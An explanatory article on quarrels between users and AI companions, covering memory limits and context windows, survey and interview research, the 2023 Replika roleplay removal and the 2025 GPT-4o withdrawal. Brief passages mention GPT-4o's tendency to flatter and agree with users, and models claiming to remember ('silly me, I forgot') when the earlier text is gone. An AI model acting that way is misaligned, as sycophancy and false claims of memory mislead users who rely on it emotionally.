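# Conflicts between people and their AI partners, and how they differ from conflicts between people

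## What an AI companion is and what counts as a conflict with one

An AI companion is an AI system that a person treats as a friend or a romantic partner. Some companies sell systems made for this, and some people form the same kind of attachment to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Users tell their companions about their day, ask for advice, flirt and sometimes plan a future together. In interviews with researchers, users also describe arguments, hurt feelings and breakups with their companions, and these often sound like trouble between two people.

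*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives a very small example of a conflict. A 23-year-old woman said her companion on the platform BIMOBIMO was usually very responsive to her emotions. One night she was angry with him and did not want to talk, so she wrote that she was going to bed and wished him goodnight. He replied "Goodnight", which upset her even more.

Most people will recognise that her goodnight was probably an invitation to ask what was wrong, but the AI companion answered it literally. Chen and Hiniker treat the episode as a failure to understand nuanced emotion and social context, which they say usually led to conflict. A human boyfriend could have sent the same one-word reply, but the possible reasons for it would have been different, and so would what the couple could have done about it the next morning.

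The episode counts as a conflict because the user feels opposed, wronged or let down by the companion and treats this as a matter between the two of them. Someone who gets an error message and curses the company has a complaint about a product, whereas the woman on BIMOBIMO was angry with *him*. The philosopher P. F. Strawson had this attitude in mind when he wrote that one can fight, but not quarrel, with someone one regards purely as an object to manage. This definition doesn't require the companion to be angry back, or even to be capable of anger.

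In practice, users move between the two attitudes. Most of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees distinguished the companion from the company behind it, and blamed the company when things went wrong. Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 users for *The fragility of AI companionship*. These users often alternated between treating the AI as a partner and treating it as a machine. One said of its affectionate messages, "You know it may not be real, but you are still moved".

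### How a companion is put together

The "he" in the goodnight quarrel is made up of several parts, and different people control different parts. The details vary by product, but the general design is much the same.

The base of an AI companion is the model, the trained program that writes the replies. It takes in text and produces a likely and fitting continuation, a fragment of a word at a time. One model typically serves many users at once. Talking to it does not ordinarily change it, so the program that writes the last message of a year-long romance is the same one that wrote the first, unless the company has replaced it.

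One user's companion differs from another's mostly because of its persona, which is the name, character and manner that written instructions give it. The app places these instructions before the conversation each time the model writes. The company may write them, or the user, or another user who has published a character for others to talk to. One of Zhang and Xie's interviewees was role-playing a date with her companion when a character of the opposite sex approached it, and the companion chatted happily with them. She was really hurt, and thought a partner ought to be loyal. Looking back, she suspected that she had left her initial settings too vague. The lack of an instruction not to flirt may almost fully explain a companion's behaviour, whereas it would be a poor excuse for a human partner.

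The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can use when it writes a reply. It has to hold the persona instructions, the recent conversation and the new message, and anything that does not fit has no influence on the reply. Many apps therefore add a stored memory, which keeps notes about the user outside the window and puts some of them back in when they look relevant. A saved note retrieved at the right moment is enough to make a user feel remembered. The same woman who got the bare "Goodnight" said that her companion would sometimes bring up a small detail she had mentioned days or even longer before, and that she felt he had genuinely remembered it.

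AI companions also have safety restrictions. Some come from training, which makes the model tend to refuse certain requests, redirect the user or add a warning. Others are separate filters that check messages to and from the model and block some of them. Users cannot easily tell which kind they have run into, because either way they see the companion suddenly behave differently.

The provider is the company that runs the companion and can change or withdraw it. It chooses the model (which it may rent from another company), decides how memory works, and sets the restrictions and the price. Any change it makes to the model, persona, memory or rules is an update. Zhang and Xie describe the provider as a third party in what looks like a relationship of two, and this is probably the most important structural fact about companions. In-laws and employers interfere with human couples, but they can't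 change who one of the partners is overnight, as a provider can.

Many apps also give users unusual powers over the companion, letting them edit its persona, correct a reply, or discard a reply and have the model write another. One of Zhang and Xie's interviewees refused for a long time to correct or refresh replies because they felt that doing so would make the relationship inauthentic. The interviewee later dropped this objection to have a smoother experience, and found it helped to think of the companion as an AI rather than a living being.

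All of this holds both for apps sold as companions and for general chatbots that users have turned into companions. Replika belongs to the first kind, as does Character.AI, where people write and share characters. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude belong to the second. Researchers' definitions have tended to favour the first kind. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) distinguishes AI companions by the social companionship they offer, yet six of its sixteen interviewees had found their partner on a general chatbot: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok. Among Zhang and Xie's 25 interviewees, 17 used ChatGPT, six used Character.AI and one used Replika. Defining companions by the product's purpose would leave out much of what researchers have studied, so it makes more sense to define them by how users treat the system.

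The distinction still matters for conflicts because a dedicated app comes with a character who is ready to be a girlfriend, while the user of a general chatbot has to develop that character through instructions or months of conversation. The provider of a general chatbot mostly had other uses in mind.

### How many people have one

Estimates of how many people have an AI companion range from a few per cent to a third, depending mainly on who is asked and what the question is. The most useful recent survey of adults is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 American internet users in May 2026 and put the detailed questions to 1,000 who used AI for social or emotional purposes. Such users make up 27% of online adults, but the qualifying purposes included amusing oneself and getting advice on personal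 matters, so many of them would not call their chatbot a companion. Within this group, 31% called their chatbot a friend and 9% had used one for romantic chat in the past six months, which is equivalent to about 8% and between 2 and 3% of all online adults, respectively.

The survey also supports the point about general chatbots. In this group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Some had shaped their chatbot's persona: 28% had told it how to treat them, 19% had named it, and 16% had customised its personality.

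Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reports a lower figure. In November 2025, the polling firm asked 1,000 American adults whether they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot, and 6% said yes. This is closer to the Elon result than the title suggests. In the Elon group, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, or roughly 10% of adults online, and that survey was conducted half a year later with gentler wording.

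The figures are higher among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. In most countries, they were more likely to rate that companionship as medium than as high or low. In *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who already had a human partner, 15% said they often chatted with an AI that acts like a committed romantic partner. The 15% figure needs some caution because the respondents came from an online panel filled by quotas, and the report's summary and main text give different percentages for what appear to be the same questions (such as 68% and 88% for the share of regular users who find it easier to talk to the AI about their feelings). The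 researchers also openly describe such relationships as "counterfeit". They cite an earlier Gallup survey in which 10% of 18- to 28-year-olds had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month, which may be the safer figure for that age group.

### What a quarrel between two people takes for granted

Communication researchers have developed theories of how couples fall out. In relational turbulence theory, which Solomon and colleagues set out in 2016, doubt plays a large part. People can be unsure what they want from a relationship, what their partner feels and intends, or where the relationship stands. When these doubts grow, and when partners get in the way of each other's plans, people tend to interpret small events more negatively and react to them more strongly. Berger and Calabrese theorized in 1975 that people respond to doubt by gathering information, whether by watching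 the other person, asking others about them, or asking them directly.

Zhang and Xie point out that theories of this family assume two parties who are conscious, have intentions and can feel. The assumption is so natural that it hardly needs stating when both parties are human. Asking a partner "what did you mean by that?" is only worth the trouble if the partner meant something. Spelled out, a quarrel between two people normally takes for granted that each of them:

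1. has interests of their own, which can clash with the other's;
2. can be hurt;
3. remembers what happened between them;
4. can explain what they did, and can change it;
5. can leave.

Suppose a human boyfriend had sent that "Goodnight". He might have missed her tone, or noticed it and been too tired or annoyed to respond to it. Either way, there would have been a fact about him for her to find out. She could have asked in the morning, and an honest answer would have told her something about the night before. He might have been hurt too, because she had been cold to him all evening. Both of them would have remembered it. If it kept happening, either could have ended the relationship, and knowing this would have given both a reason to make an effort. Repair is what a couple does to restore the relationship after a conflict, by explaining, apologising or behaving differently, and it draws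 on nearly everything in the list.

The companion wrote "Goodnight" because it was a fitting continuation of the text so far, not out of tiredness or spite. If the woman had asked for the reason, the model would very likely have given a good one, perhaps with an apology. But it would have produced that explanation in the same way, so the explanation might not have described how the first reply came about. She might well have changed the companion's behaviour by saving an instruction in the persona or the memory to ask what is wrong whenever she says goodnight abruptly, and this would possibly have worked better than it does on most boyfriends. The woman in Zhang and Xie's study whose companion had chatted to someone else on their role-played date handled surprises this way. She would ask the companion why it had written something and how they should fix it, work out that her own settings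 were at fault, and adjust them. Explaining behaviour and changing it go together in a person, but a user can change a companion's behaviour even if the companion can't explain it accurately.

The other conditions raise similar questions. A companion can write that it is hurt, but philosophers disagree about whether anything could hurt it. Zhang and Xie assume that its emotions are simulated. It cannot leave the user, though its provider can shut it down. The provider certainly has an interest in the conversation. Chen and Hiniker stress that commercial companies run these systems and profit when users invest in the relationship. A human partner who wants the user to stay up talking wants it for his or her own sake, whereas a companion's messages urging the same thing may benefit a company that the user has never considered part of the relationship.

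People do not always meet the five conditions, so it would be unfair to require that companions do. People forget promises and lie about their reasons, and some stay in bad relationships because they cannot afford to leave. The conditions describe what partners expect of each other, and why it hurts when one of them is not met. A companion may satisfy one condition fairly well and another not at all, and which ones are missing depends on the kind of conflict. Considering each condition separately is therefore more informative than asking in general whether a quarrel with an AI is real.

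### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the detail about conflicts comes from interviews. For example, Chen and Hiniker, at the University of Washington, studied how young adults' romances with AI companions begin, develop and end, and what effects the users see in their own lives. They recruited sixteen people through Reddit, the Chinese platform RedNote and Discord communities devoted to companion apps, and by writing directly to people who had posted about their relationships. All sixteen had begun their romance between the ages of 18 and 25. Half were women, and they came from seven countries. Four of the relationships had lasted less than three months and four between one and two years, with the rest in between. Ten were ongoing at the time of the study.

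The interviews took place over Zoom in the spring and summer of 2026 and lasted 66 minutes on average, nearly 18 hours in all. Participants were asked about the course of their relationship, including whether they had ever had an argument or a breakup with the companion. Afterwards they could take part in what the researchers call a diary study. Over one week, they went through their old chats and posted screenshots on an online board with thirteen prompts, including one for conversations with tension. Twelve did this, and a thirteenth handed over a complete chat log instead. Diary studies usually begin with the diary, but Chen and Hiniker put the interview first so that people could get to know the researcher before deciding whether to show their private messages.

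The screenshots are valuable because they preserve the companion's words, which users in interviews have to recall weeks or months later. But the participants chose what to share, and a reader sees each excerpt without the hundreds of messages around it.

Thirteen of the sixteen had experienced conflicts with their companion, and seven had gone through a breakup, after which five came back. That is a high proportion, but the sample is small. Even if it were a random sample of young adults in AI romances, which it is not, the result would be compatible with a true share of about 55% to 95%. The Elon survey suggests that conflict is much rarer among ordinary users, only 4% of whom said that their chatbot at times hurts their feelings. One respondent praised AI for its patience: "It doesn't argue. It might disagree but AI is endlessly patient". The two findings can both be right, because few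 people in the Elon group used AI for romance, and a person can have an argument without hurt feelings. Conflict probably becomes common when people are deeply involved with a companion, and most users probably never get that far, but no survey has yet asked a large sample of people in AI romances about conflict.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, the second of Chen and Hiniker's papers, studies the same sixteen people as the first. The participant tables match row by row, including ages and platforms. The first paper is about the course and effects of the relationships, while the second is about how the companions behave, and they often quote different remarks. But when both describe a companion that upset its user, they may be describing the same event, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

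Zhang and Xie interviewed a separate, somewhat older sample of 25 people aged 21 to 34. Three quarters were women, and the interviewees lived in Europe, Asia, North America and Australia. The researchers recruited them through Chinese social media, mainly RedNote, and by asking interviewees to suggest others. They deliberately steered the interviews towards moments of uncertainty, discomfort or confusion. This is a sensible way to learn about trouble, but it may make the relationships look more troubled in the findings than they felt from week to week.

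Most of the literature shares these studies' weaknesses, and several of them bias the results in the same direction. People who post about their AI partner or join a forum about it are probably more attached than the average user and have more to tell. Chen and Hiniker warn that such power users may differ from people who try a companion casually. Almost all the evidence also depends on what users remember and how they interpret it. When a user says that a companion turned cold after an update, the report is good evidence of the coldness but much weaker evidence of its cause. Interviews can provide strong evidence that a type of conflict exists and show in some detail how it unfolds. They cannot establish how often it happens, or whether the companion caused the changes that users see in themselves.

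Stigma is harder to correct for because it may bias people's accounts in either direction. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees thought the worst part of the relationship was that "you can't tell anyone". Another said he hated lying to his artist friends, who were strongly against AI. People in that position may play down the quarrels to avoid looking foolish, or play them up to show that they have kept their distance from the AI. These two agreed to talk to a researcher, but others with the same secret presumably saw the recruitment post and didn't respond.

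## When the companion forgets

A 22-year-old man told Chen and Hiniker that he used to talk to his ChatGPT companion about almost everything. His mother had always been emotionally abusive towards him, his stepfather found it hard to express emotions, and there were family matters he couldn't tell his friends about, so he felt the companion was the only one he could turn to. One day, he argued with his mother and felt frustrated and sad. The companion hadn't written anything to upset him that day, but he didn't go to her because "her context keeps breaking" and explaining the whole background again seemed like too much work.

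An 18-year-old woman with a companion on DeepSeek opened the app one day and found that part of their conversation had disappeared. After she updated the app, she could no longer open the chat at all. She emailed the company and filed a support ticket, thinking at first that someone could fix the problem, and kept looking for the chat. "Every time I found nothing there, it felt like another major blow", she said. Later she learned that the conversation might never come back. A length limit, the update or some other fault could have caused the loss. Some services make users start a new chat when the old one gets too long, but she had never received a notice about this.

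Users call both cases forgetting. The man's old messages probably still existed but weren't reaching the model when it wrote its replies, while the woman's were gone, or at least out of her reach.

### How forgetting happens

A companion can use only the information about its user that is in its context window, and each message in a long chat takes up more of that window. Once the window is full, the app has to leave something out, typically the oldest messages.

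Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (Danisan, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, gives window sizes for the two products its interviewees used, Character.AI and ChatGPT. The Character.AI figures come from an online post, and the ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI.

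Suppose someone chats with a companion for half an hour a day, with one exchange a minute, in which the user writes 20 words and the companion 80. That makes 3,000 words a day, or about 4,000 tokens. If the persona instructions and stored notes take up 1,000 tokens, the number of days of chat that fit in the context window is the window size in tokens minus 1,000, divided by 4,000.

| Product | Window in tokens | Chat that fits |
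|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, free | 3,000 | 15 minutes |
| Character.AI, paid | 5,000 | 1 day |
| ChatGPT, free | 16,000 | just under 4 days |
| ChatGPT, cheapest paid plan | 32,000 | a little over a week |
| ChatGPT, Pro | 128,000 | about four and a half weeks |

On these assumptions, something the user confided to free ChatGPT on Monday would have dropped out of the context window by the weekend. Heavier use fills the window much faster. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees went from chatting two hours a day to chatting from waking until she fell asleep. At the same pace, eight hours a day would fill even the largest of these windows in two days. A window of a million tokens would last the half-hour user about eight months, still less time than many of the relationships in these studies had lasted.

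Many apps therefore condense older conversations into summaries, which leave things out. The man's argument might be stored as "user had a conflict with his mother", without what she said or why it was worse than the last time, which may be the details he didn't want to explain again. Still, condensing can work better than keeping everything. In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that stores session summaries, particular episodes and a profile of the user. Across four models, its replies scored 11.4% higher for emotional intelligence than replies written with the full raw chat history. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the system, and an AI model did the scoring. But two other memory methods also scored higher than the raw history, which makes the result easier to believe.

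A companion app's stored notes are useful only if it retrieves the right ones. It typically picks the notes that most resemble the new message, but resemblance is a poor guide to what suits the moment. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight users about their companions' memory. In three cases, the companion acted on a memory that may have been accurate but did not suit the moment. One user had asked for an iced drink to cool down, and in the next turn the companion reminded them not to have anything cold. Another was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because she had been low two days earlier. In the third case, a companion interrupted a life-or-death scene in a role-play to soothe a recorded fear of thunder.

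Guo and colleagues then wrote instructions that make a model check whether a memory is still valid, permitted and useful before using it. Depending on the result, the model ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user before using it. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies by 15 and 23 percentage points, although the advantage was uncertain for the GPT and Claude models. No users have yet compared the replies.

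A new chat contains only the persona instructions and whatever the stored memory adds. This may be what the man meant by a breaking context. Some people want to start fresh, however. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees had opened a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it, and objected when the problem came up anyway.

Some lapses that users call forgetting have little to do with storage. One of Danisan's interviewees had been in a small car crash and told ChatGPT that they were the driver of car B. It kept writing their letter from car A's point of view, even after they repeated the correction. The correction was almost certainly still in the context window, but the model failed to use it, so a longer memory would not have helped.

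Some systems are designed to forget. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of how companions store memory, describes a component called Ombre Brain that imitates the way human memories fade. Some other companions record their own interpretations of the user without the user confirming them. A mistaken note may be worse than a missing one because it can come up repeatedly.

### What products remember now

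AI memory has improved quickly, and ChatGPT's is the best documented. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced saved memories, a list of things users could ask ChatGPT to keep for later chats. A year later, ChatGPT began to use more than that list, as a background process called "dreaming" picks out material from past chats, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. In January 2026, paying subscribers got a version that finds details in old chats more reliably and shows which chat they came from, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's improved memory makes it feel way more personal*.

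In June 2026, OpenAI released a new memory system for ChatGPT to paying users in the United States, with free users and other countries to follow within weeks. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own test results. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, which still leaves about one fact in six unrecalled. Over the same period, the score for following the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, and the score for accuracy over long periods rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

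Most of the evidence on how users react is older than these changes. Danisan interviewed the twelve people in July and August 2025, and nine of them used free versions. The man who stopped confiding in his companion spoke in the spring or summer of 2026, when ChatGPT could already draw on past chats, though he may not have had the June system. His complaint suggests that the problem still existed, but it was probably more common a year earlier.

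### When users take it personally

Not all of Danisan's twelve interviewees were in relationships with their chatbots. Seven had started using ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only two had gone to a chatbot for company at first. But one of those seven now called ChatGPT "Bestie", and another treated it as a friend and therapist called Chippy. Eleven of the twelve described at least one memory lapse, but Danisan had asked for people who had experienced one, so that figure doesn't measure how common lapses are. The interviews are more useful for showing which lapses hurt.

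The usual reaction was annoyance. Six people described a stronger reaction when the chatbot had lost information that was personal to them. One compared it to a sister forgetting their birthday. Another had spent at least 30 hours talking to one Character.AI bot, which they called "a huge crutch" at the time, and found it incredibly frustrating when the bot lost what they had said about themselves. They now expect lapses, which are still upsetting "but not enough to make me have a panic attack". By contrast, someone who described the chatbot as just a robot felt disappointed for perhaps "a millisecond".

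Danisan argues that the hurt depends more on the situation than on whether the user believes the chatbot is like a person. One participant called it "just a machine" but said that forgotten personal details would hurt more, because "it feels like it is not listening". Twelve interviews can't fully separate the effect of the topic from the effect of attachment, since people who are attached to a chatbot also tell it more. Better evidence that the topic matters comes from a contrast within one participant, who wouldn't have cared much if ChatGPT forgot a question about paint colours but did care about a nutrition plan and a work situation.

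When the chatbot forgot something, most people tried to repair the conversation by correcting the chatbot, repeating the information, or steering the story somewhere else. One person started a new chat and pasted in the background. Another, who jokingly called their method gaslighting, kept repeating their version of events until the bot went along with it, and abandoned the bot if that failed. Repetition works because it puts the claim back into the chatbot's context window, whether or not the claim is true.

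Over the longer term, three people became less open, like the man with the ChatGPT companion. One of them said that "you just know at that point that it's just the ones and zeros". Two others remained as open as before or became more so. Danisan found that few people quit outright, but people who quit are less likely to visit a chatbot forum and answer a recruitment message.

### What users blame

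*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) draws on a much larger but shallower body of evidence. The researchers started with 1.38 million posts from 60 Reddit communities and kept those in which the writer clearly described their own romantic or sexual involvement with an AI. The final analysis covered 3,292 posts by 2,817 people, from July 2017 to August 2025. A program sorted the posts into topics by similarity of wording, and the researchers read samples, named the topics and grouped them.

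Technical issues were the largest group, at 31% of posts. Another 26% concerned the platforms' rules and moderation, and only 6% were mainly about affection and happiness with the AI partner. The odds that a post belonged to the technical group rose by about 19% a year, while the odds that it belonged to the affection group fell by about 30% a year.

The program put each post in only one group, so a post counted as technical can also be about love. The counts therefore don't show that technical problems have replaced love. One post in the technical group came from someone who loved their Replika "wife", had told her things they had told nobody else, and hated that "she doesn't remember everything". People also tend to post when something goes wrong, and the phrases Chang and colleagues used to build their first set of examples included "bug ruined our chats" and "deleted her". Both would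 raise the share of posts about trouble.

The technical posts don't measure forgetting either. Many are about logins, refunds or lost accounts. Complaints that a companion had forgotten the user's name or their "wedding" date mostly fell in a different group, on risky and undesired behaviour by the bot. The odds for that group fell by about 41% a year. Better memory could be part of the reason, but Chang and colleagues don't report memory complaints separately.

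Chang and colleagues found that writers frequently blamed disruptions on the infrastructure, such as updates, filters, subscriptions and memory resets, rather than on a breakdown between the partners. They give no count, but the finding agrees with Chen and Hiniker's interviews, in which most people blamed the company. However, some of the Reddit users interpreted memory loss as indifference. A user can know that the company is at fault and still feel that the companion doesn't care.

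*Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) describes a similar mixture in Reddit's Replika community. The paper includes 866 records about lost continuity, in which the word "Reset" appears 315 times. The causes included system errors and freezes, but users wrote about a "loss of progress" and expected to have to rebuild intimacy over time, as people do after losing trust in each other.

### When a human partner forgets

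If a boyfriend forgets his girlfriend's birthday, that can be evidence that it didn't matter much to him, because people tend to remember what they pay attention to and think about again later. This is weak evidence, since people who care also forget when they are tired or overworked. But she can weigh it against what else she knows about him, ask him about it, and see whether he remembers next year.

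A companion's forgetting usually carries no such information. When text drops out of the context window because of its age, a confession about a dead parent is lost along with a remark about lunch from the same time. Summaries and retrieval keep some things and not others, but by rules that the provider or developer chose, so if a lapse reflects anyone's priorities, they are more likely the company's. The amount a companion can remember may also depend on the user's subscription. Free users of ChatGPT, for example, get an eighth of the window that Pro users get.

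The same reasoning applies when a companion remembers. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees was delighted when a companion asked whether the jasmine from last time had dried yet. The question was good evidence that the system had stored and retrieved a note about the jasmine, but hardly any evidence of affection.

Apologies also lose some of their value. One of Danisan's interviewees imitated ChatGPT's typical response to a reminder as "Oh yes, ha ha, silly me. I forgot". A person who says this has usually just remembered, but a model can write it even when the earlier conversation is not in its context window, because that is how people respond to reminders. Another of Guo and colleagues' interviewees sensibly tested for this by looking for specific details that matched the earlier episode instead of accepting a claim to remember it.

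Being forgotten hurts even when it isn't evidence of not caring, probably partly because people value being known. Danisan cites the psychologists Schroeder and Fishbach (2024), who found that feeling known by a partner is an important predictor of satisfaction with the relationship. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users of AI companions described a growing sense of being known, built on shared history. A lapse takes some of this away even if nobody meant anything by it. It also leaves the user to explain everything again, which was enough to keep the man from talking to his companion after the argument with his mother.

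Dementia may be the closest human comparison. One Danisan interviewee said they talked to their companions as they would to "a human with dementia". Someone whose husband has dementia knows that his forgetting doesn't mean he loves them less, but it can still be painful. The husband, however, once shared the memories and loses something too, while it is much more doubtful that a companion loses anything.

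### Who keeps the records

Many users respond by keeping their own record of the relationship. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, describes custom instructions and "anchoring/ritual files" that users write and share. One popular technique for preserving what a user called the companion's "voice DNA" is to have the companion describe its own style in detail, save the description, and put it back into the instructions whenever the style drifts. One of Danisan's interviewees copied out whole chat logs and summarized them in bullet points. Another, on Character.AI, used the memory section and pinned important messages.

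BBC Science Focus' *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* reports that Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, uploads summaries of the relationship each time she talks to Teddy, her companion on Claude. When a journalist sent questions for Teddy, the answers included the line "She carries the entire relationship". The article does not quote Vera complaining about the work, but the model's description of who does it is about right.

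*Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) uses the term "continuity labour" for the effort of keeping a long collaboration with an AI usable. The term comes from a study of someone developing a mobile app with an AI assistant, and Çögenli arrived at it while writing a manuscript with Claude. Although it was not coined for romantic relationships, it fits Vera's summaries well.

Human couples often divide this work unequally too, with one partner remembering all the birthdays and doctor's appointments. That partner can complain, and the other can take over the calendar. A companion's user can really only pass the work to the provider, by relying on automatic memory, and then has to check what it has kept, which is not easy. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary does not necessarily include every detail the memory can draw on. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT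 bring the matter up less often but does not delete the source.

Keeping the records gives the user some control. A user who writes the summary can leave out last week's quarrel, and the companion will have no other record of it. A file on her own computer would also have helped the woman on DeepSeek, because she could have used it to brief a new chat.

However, it might not have felt like getting him back. A 20-year-old woman with a companion on the Chinese app Maoxiang told Chen and Hiniker that even when his memories survived an update, she wondered whether he was "still himself" or another model that had "inherited these memories", since the company might have changed the model behind the character.

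## When the provider changes the companion overnight

The woman on Maoxiang could only guess whether the company had replaced the model behind her companion. Replika users had much less doubt in February 2023, when their companions kept the same names and faces but suddenly stopped behaving like the partners the users knew.

### What happened to Replika

Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, built an early version of the chatbot from the text messages of a close friend who had died. Rocha (2025), in *We Share an Unbreakable Bond*, describes how it became a companion app that Kuyda's company, Luka, advertised mainly for friendship and romance. Many users came to regard their Replika as a partner or spouse. For some, the relationship included erotic roleplay, in which user and companion write a sexual scene together.

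In early February 2023, Replika users noticed that their companions, which had eagerly joined in when users made sexual remarks, now aggressively changed the subject. Luka had not announced the change, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*, and Kuyda's previous post on the users' Reddit forum had only described technical advances. In the same month, Italy's data protection authority prohibited Replika from processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, links the removal of erotic roleplay to the authority's concerns about minors, but adult subscribers in other countries lost the feature too.

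Instead of the old replies, users often got scripted messages. Reissman's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* quotes Rocha, who described them as corporate-sounding and sometimes legal in tone, depending on which word had triggered them. Rocha studied a Replika forum with 79,000 members and found that companions seemed most real to users when the writing was personal and emotional, with jokes, slang and even typos. This helps explain why the scripted messages did so much damage. A legal notice in the middle of a love scene has none of these qualities, so it could make the whole character seem false, not just the sexual part.

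Many users called their companions "lobotomized". One wrote that what remained was a "brain damaged husk Luka keeps alive to lure me back". Travis Butterworth, who owns a leather shop in Denver and thinks of his Replika as his wife, told a journalist that "Lily Rose is a shell of her former self". UnHerd's *‘I am just a digital creation.’ (Replika)* (2023) also quotes what he said next: "What breaks my heart is that she knows it". Lily Rose may well have written something like that, but it would be poor evidence that she knew anything, because models often agree with users who complain that they have changed.

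Users disagreed about who was to blame for the change. Boles writes that some perceived it as a romantic rejection. In one of the Reddit posts that Chang and colleagues collected, a user complained that "My replika isn't his horny self", as if the Replika's character had changed rather than the company's policy. Others blamed Luka and saw both themselves and their companions as its victims. They advised each other to be gentle with their Replikas and to reassure them that the scripted messages were not their fault.

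According to Longreads, users were so distressed that the forum's moderators posted suicide prevention resources. A Norwegian woman in her 50s said that Max, the companion she had "married" in the app, helped her manage lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks. If a companion turned cold, someone in her position could lose that help as well as erotic roleplay.

Luka restored the feature in March. Butterworth, who had been devastated four days earlier, was overjoyed. But according to Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, only "legacy users" got it back, presumably people who had joined before the change. The case in Italy ended in 2025 with a 5 million euro fine for Luka, and the app remains banned there.

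### What the Reddit posts can show

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues measured the reaction in a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which Boles summarises. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing those from the 30 days before a major update to each product with those from the 30 days after. They classified the posts by tone and main emotion, and recorded whether the writer expressed loss or mentioned mental health.

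On the Replika forum, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. Sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope".

The forum's members were probably much the same people in January as in February, so most of the jump was likely a response to the update. But angry people post more, so the 38% of posts that were negative may overstate the share of users who were unhappy. Suppose that 13 out of 100 members were already unhappy, and that after the update they posted four times as often as everyone else. The negative share of posts would rise to 37% without any more members becoming unhappy. This is an extreme case, and many users clearly did become unhappy.

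De Freitas notes that the mental health figures are based on language, not clinical assessments. He also expects Reddit users to react more extremely than the average person. The study can't separate the effect of the app's design from that of users' circumstances, such as having few friends offline.

The Replika affair also doesn't show that these relationships are mostly about sex. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for AI companions, found that sexual content was the main topic of less than 8% of posts about relationships, while companionship and romance were each the main topic of about six times as many. Users may keep their sex lives out of public forums, and the researchers gave each post only one main topic, so a post about companionship could also mention erotic roleplay. Still, much of the public mourning was for a partner whose character had changed, and sex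 was one part of that.

The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* describes a smaller study, in which researchers collected detailed written answers from 29 people aged 16 to 72 who used Replika's romantic partner mode. The researchers described what followed the change to erotic roleplay as "relational turbulence". The term fits how the users felt, but they had to work out what Luka wanted rather than what a partner wanted.

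### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. Boles writes that OpenAI had advertised the new model ahead of time. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less inclined to flatter users and agree with them.

Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, with petitions and personal testimonials. Ingram reports in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots* that some compared losing the old model to losing a friend. OpenAI at first would not let users go back, but then relented and restored GPT-4o. About six months later, in February 2026, it retired the model from ChatGPT.

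De Freitas and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison with Replika:

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Erotic roleplay removed | GPT-4o replaced by GPT-5 |
| Announced in advance | No | Yes |
| Negative posts in the 30 days before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts in the 30 days after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that mention mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

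The reaction was stronger on the Replika forum, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But OpenAI's advance notice may also have made the reaction to GPT-5 milder. People on a ChatGPT forum use the product for many purposes, so some of the negative posts about GPT-5 probably came from people who disliked its answers to work questions and had never thought of it as a friend. We can't tell how much each difference mattered from only two updates that differ in so many ways.

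A researcher at Syracuse University analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports that about 27% of them showed emotional attachment, with writers naming GPT-4o or describing it as a friend or a source of support. The researcher concluded that the key factor in the protest was the forced switch, which left users no choice, and that attachment alone did not drive it. This is plausible, but the posts came from a campaign to keep the old model, so the sample would leave out people who quietly grieved or switched.

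### Why a new model has a new manner

Users often expect an update to make the companion smarter but otherwise leave it unchanged, which is difficult because of how companies train models. According to Rocha, Replika's model first learns patterns from a large body of text, then learns from examples of suitable dialogue, and finally from people's ratings of its replies. A new model goes through similar stages with different texts, examples and ratings. Its warmth, jokes and readiness to flirt come from the same training as its ability to solve problems, so there is no separate personality component that the company could move from the old model to the new one.

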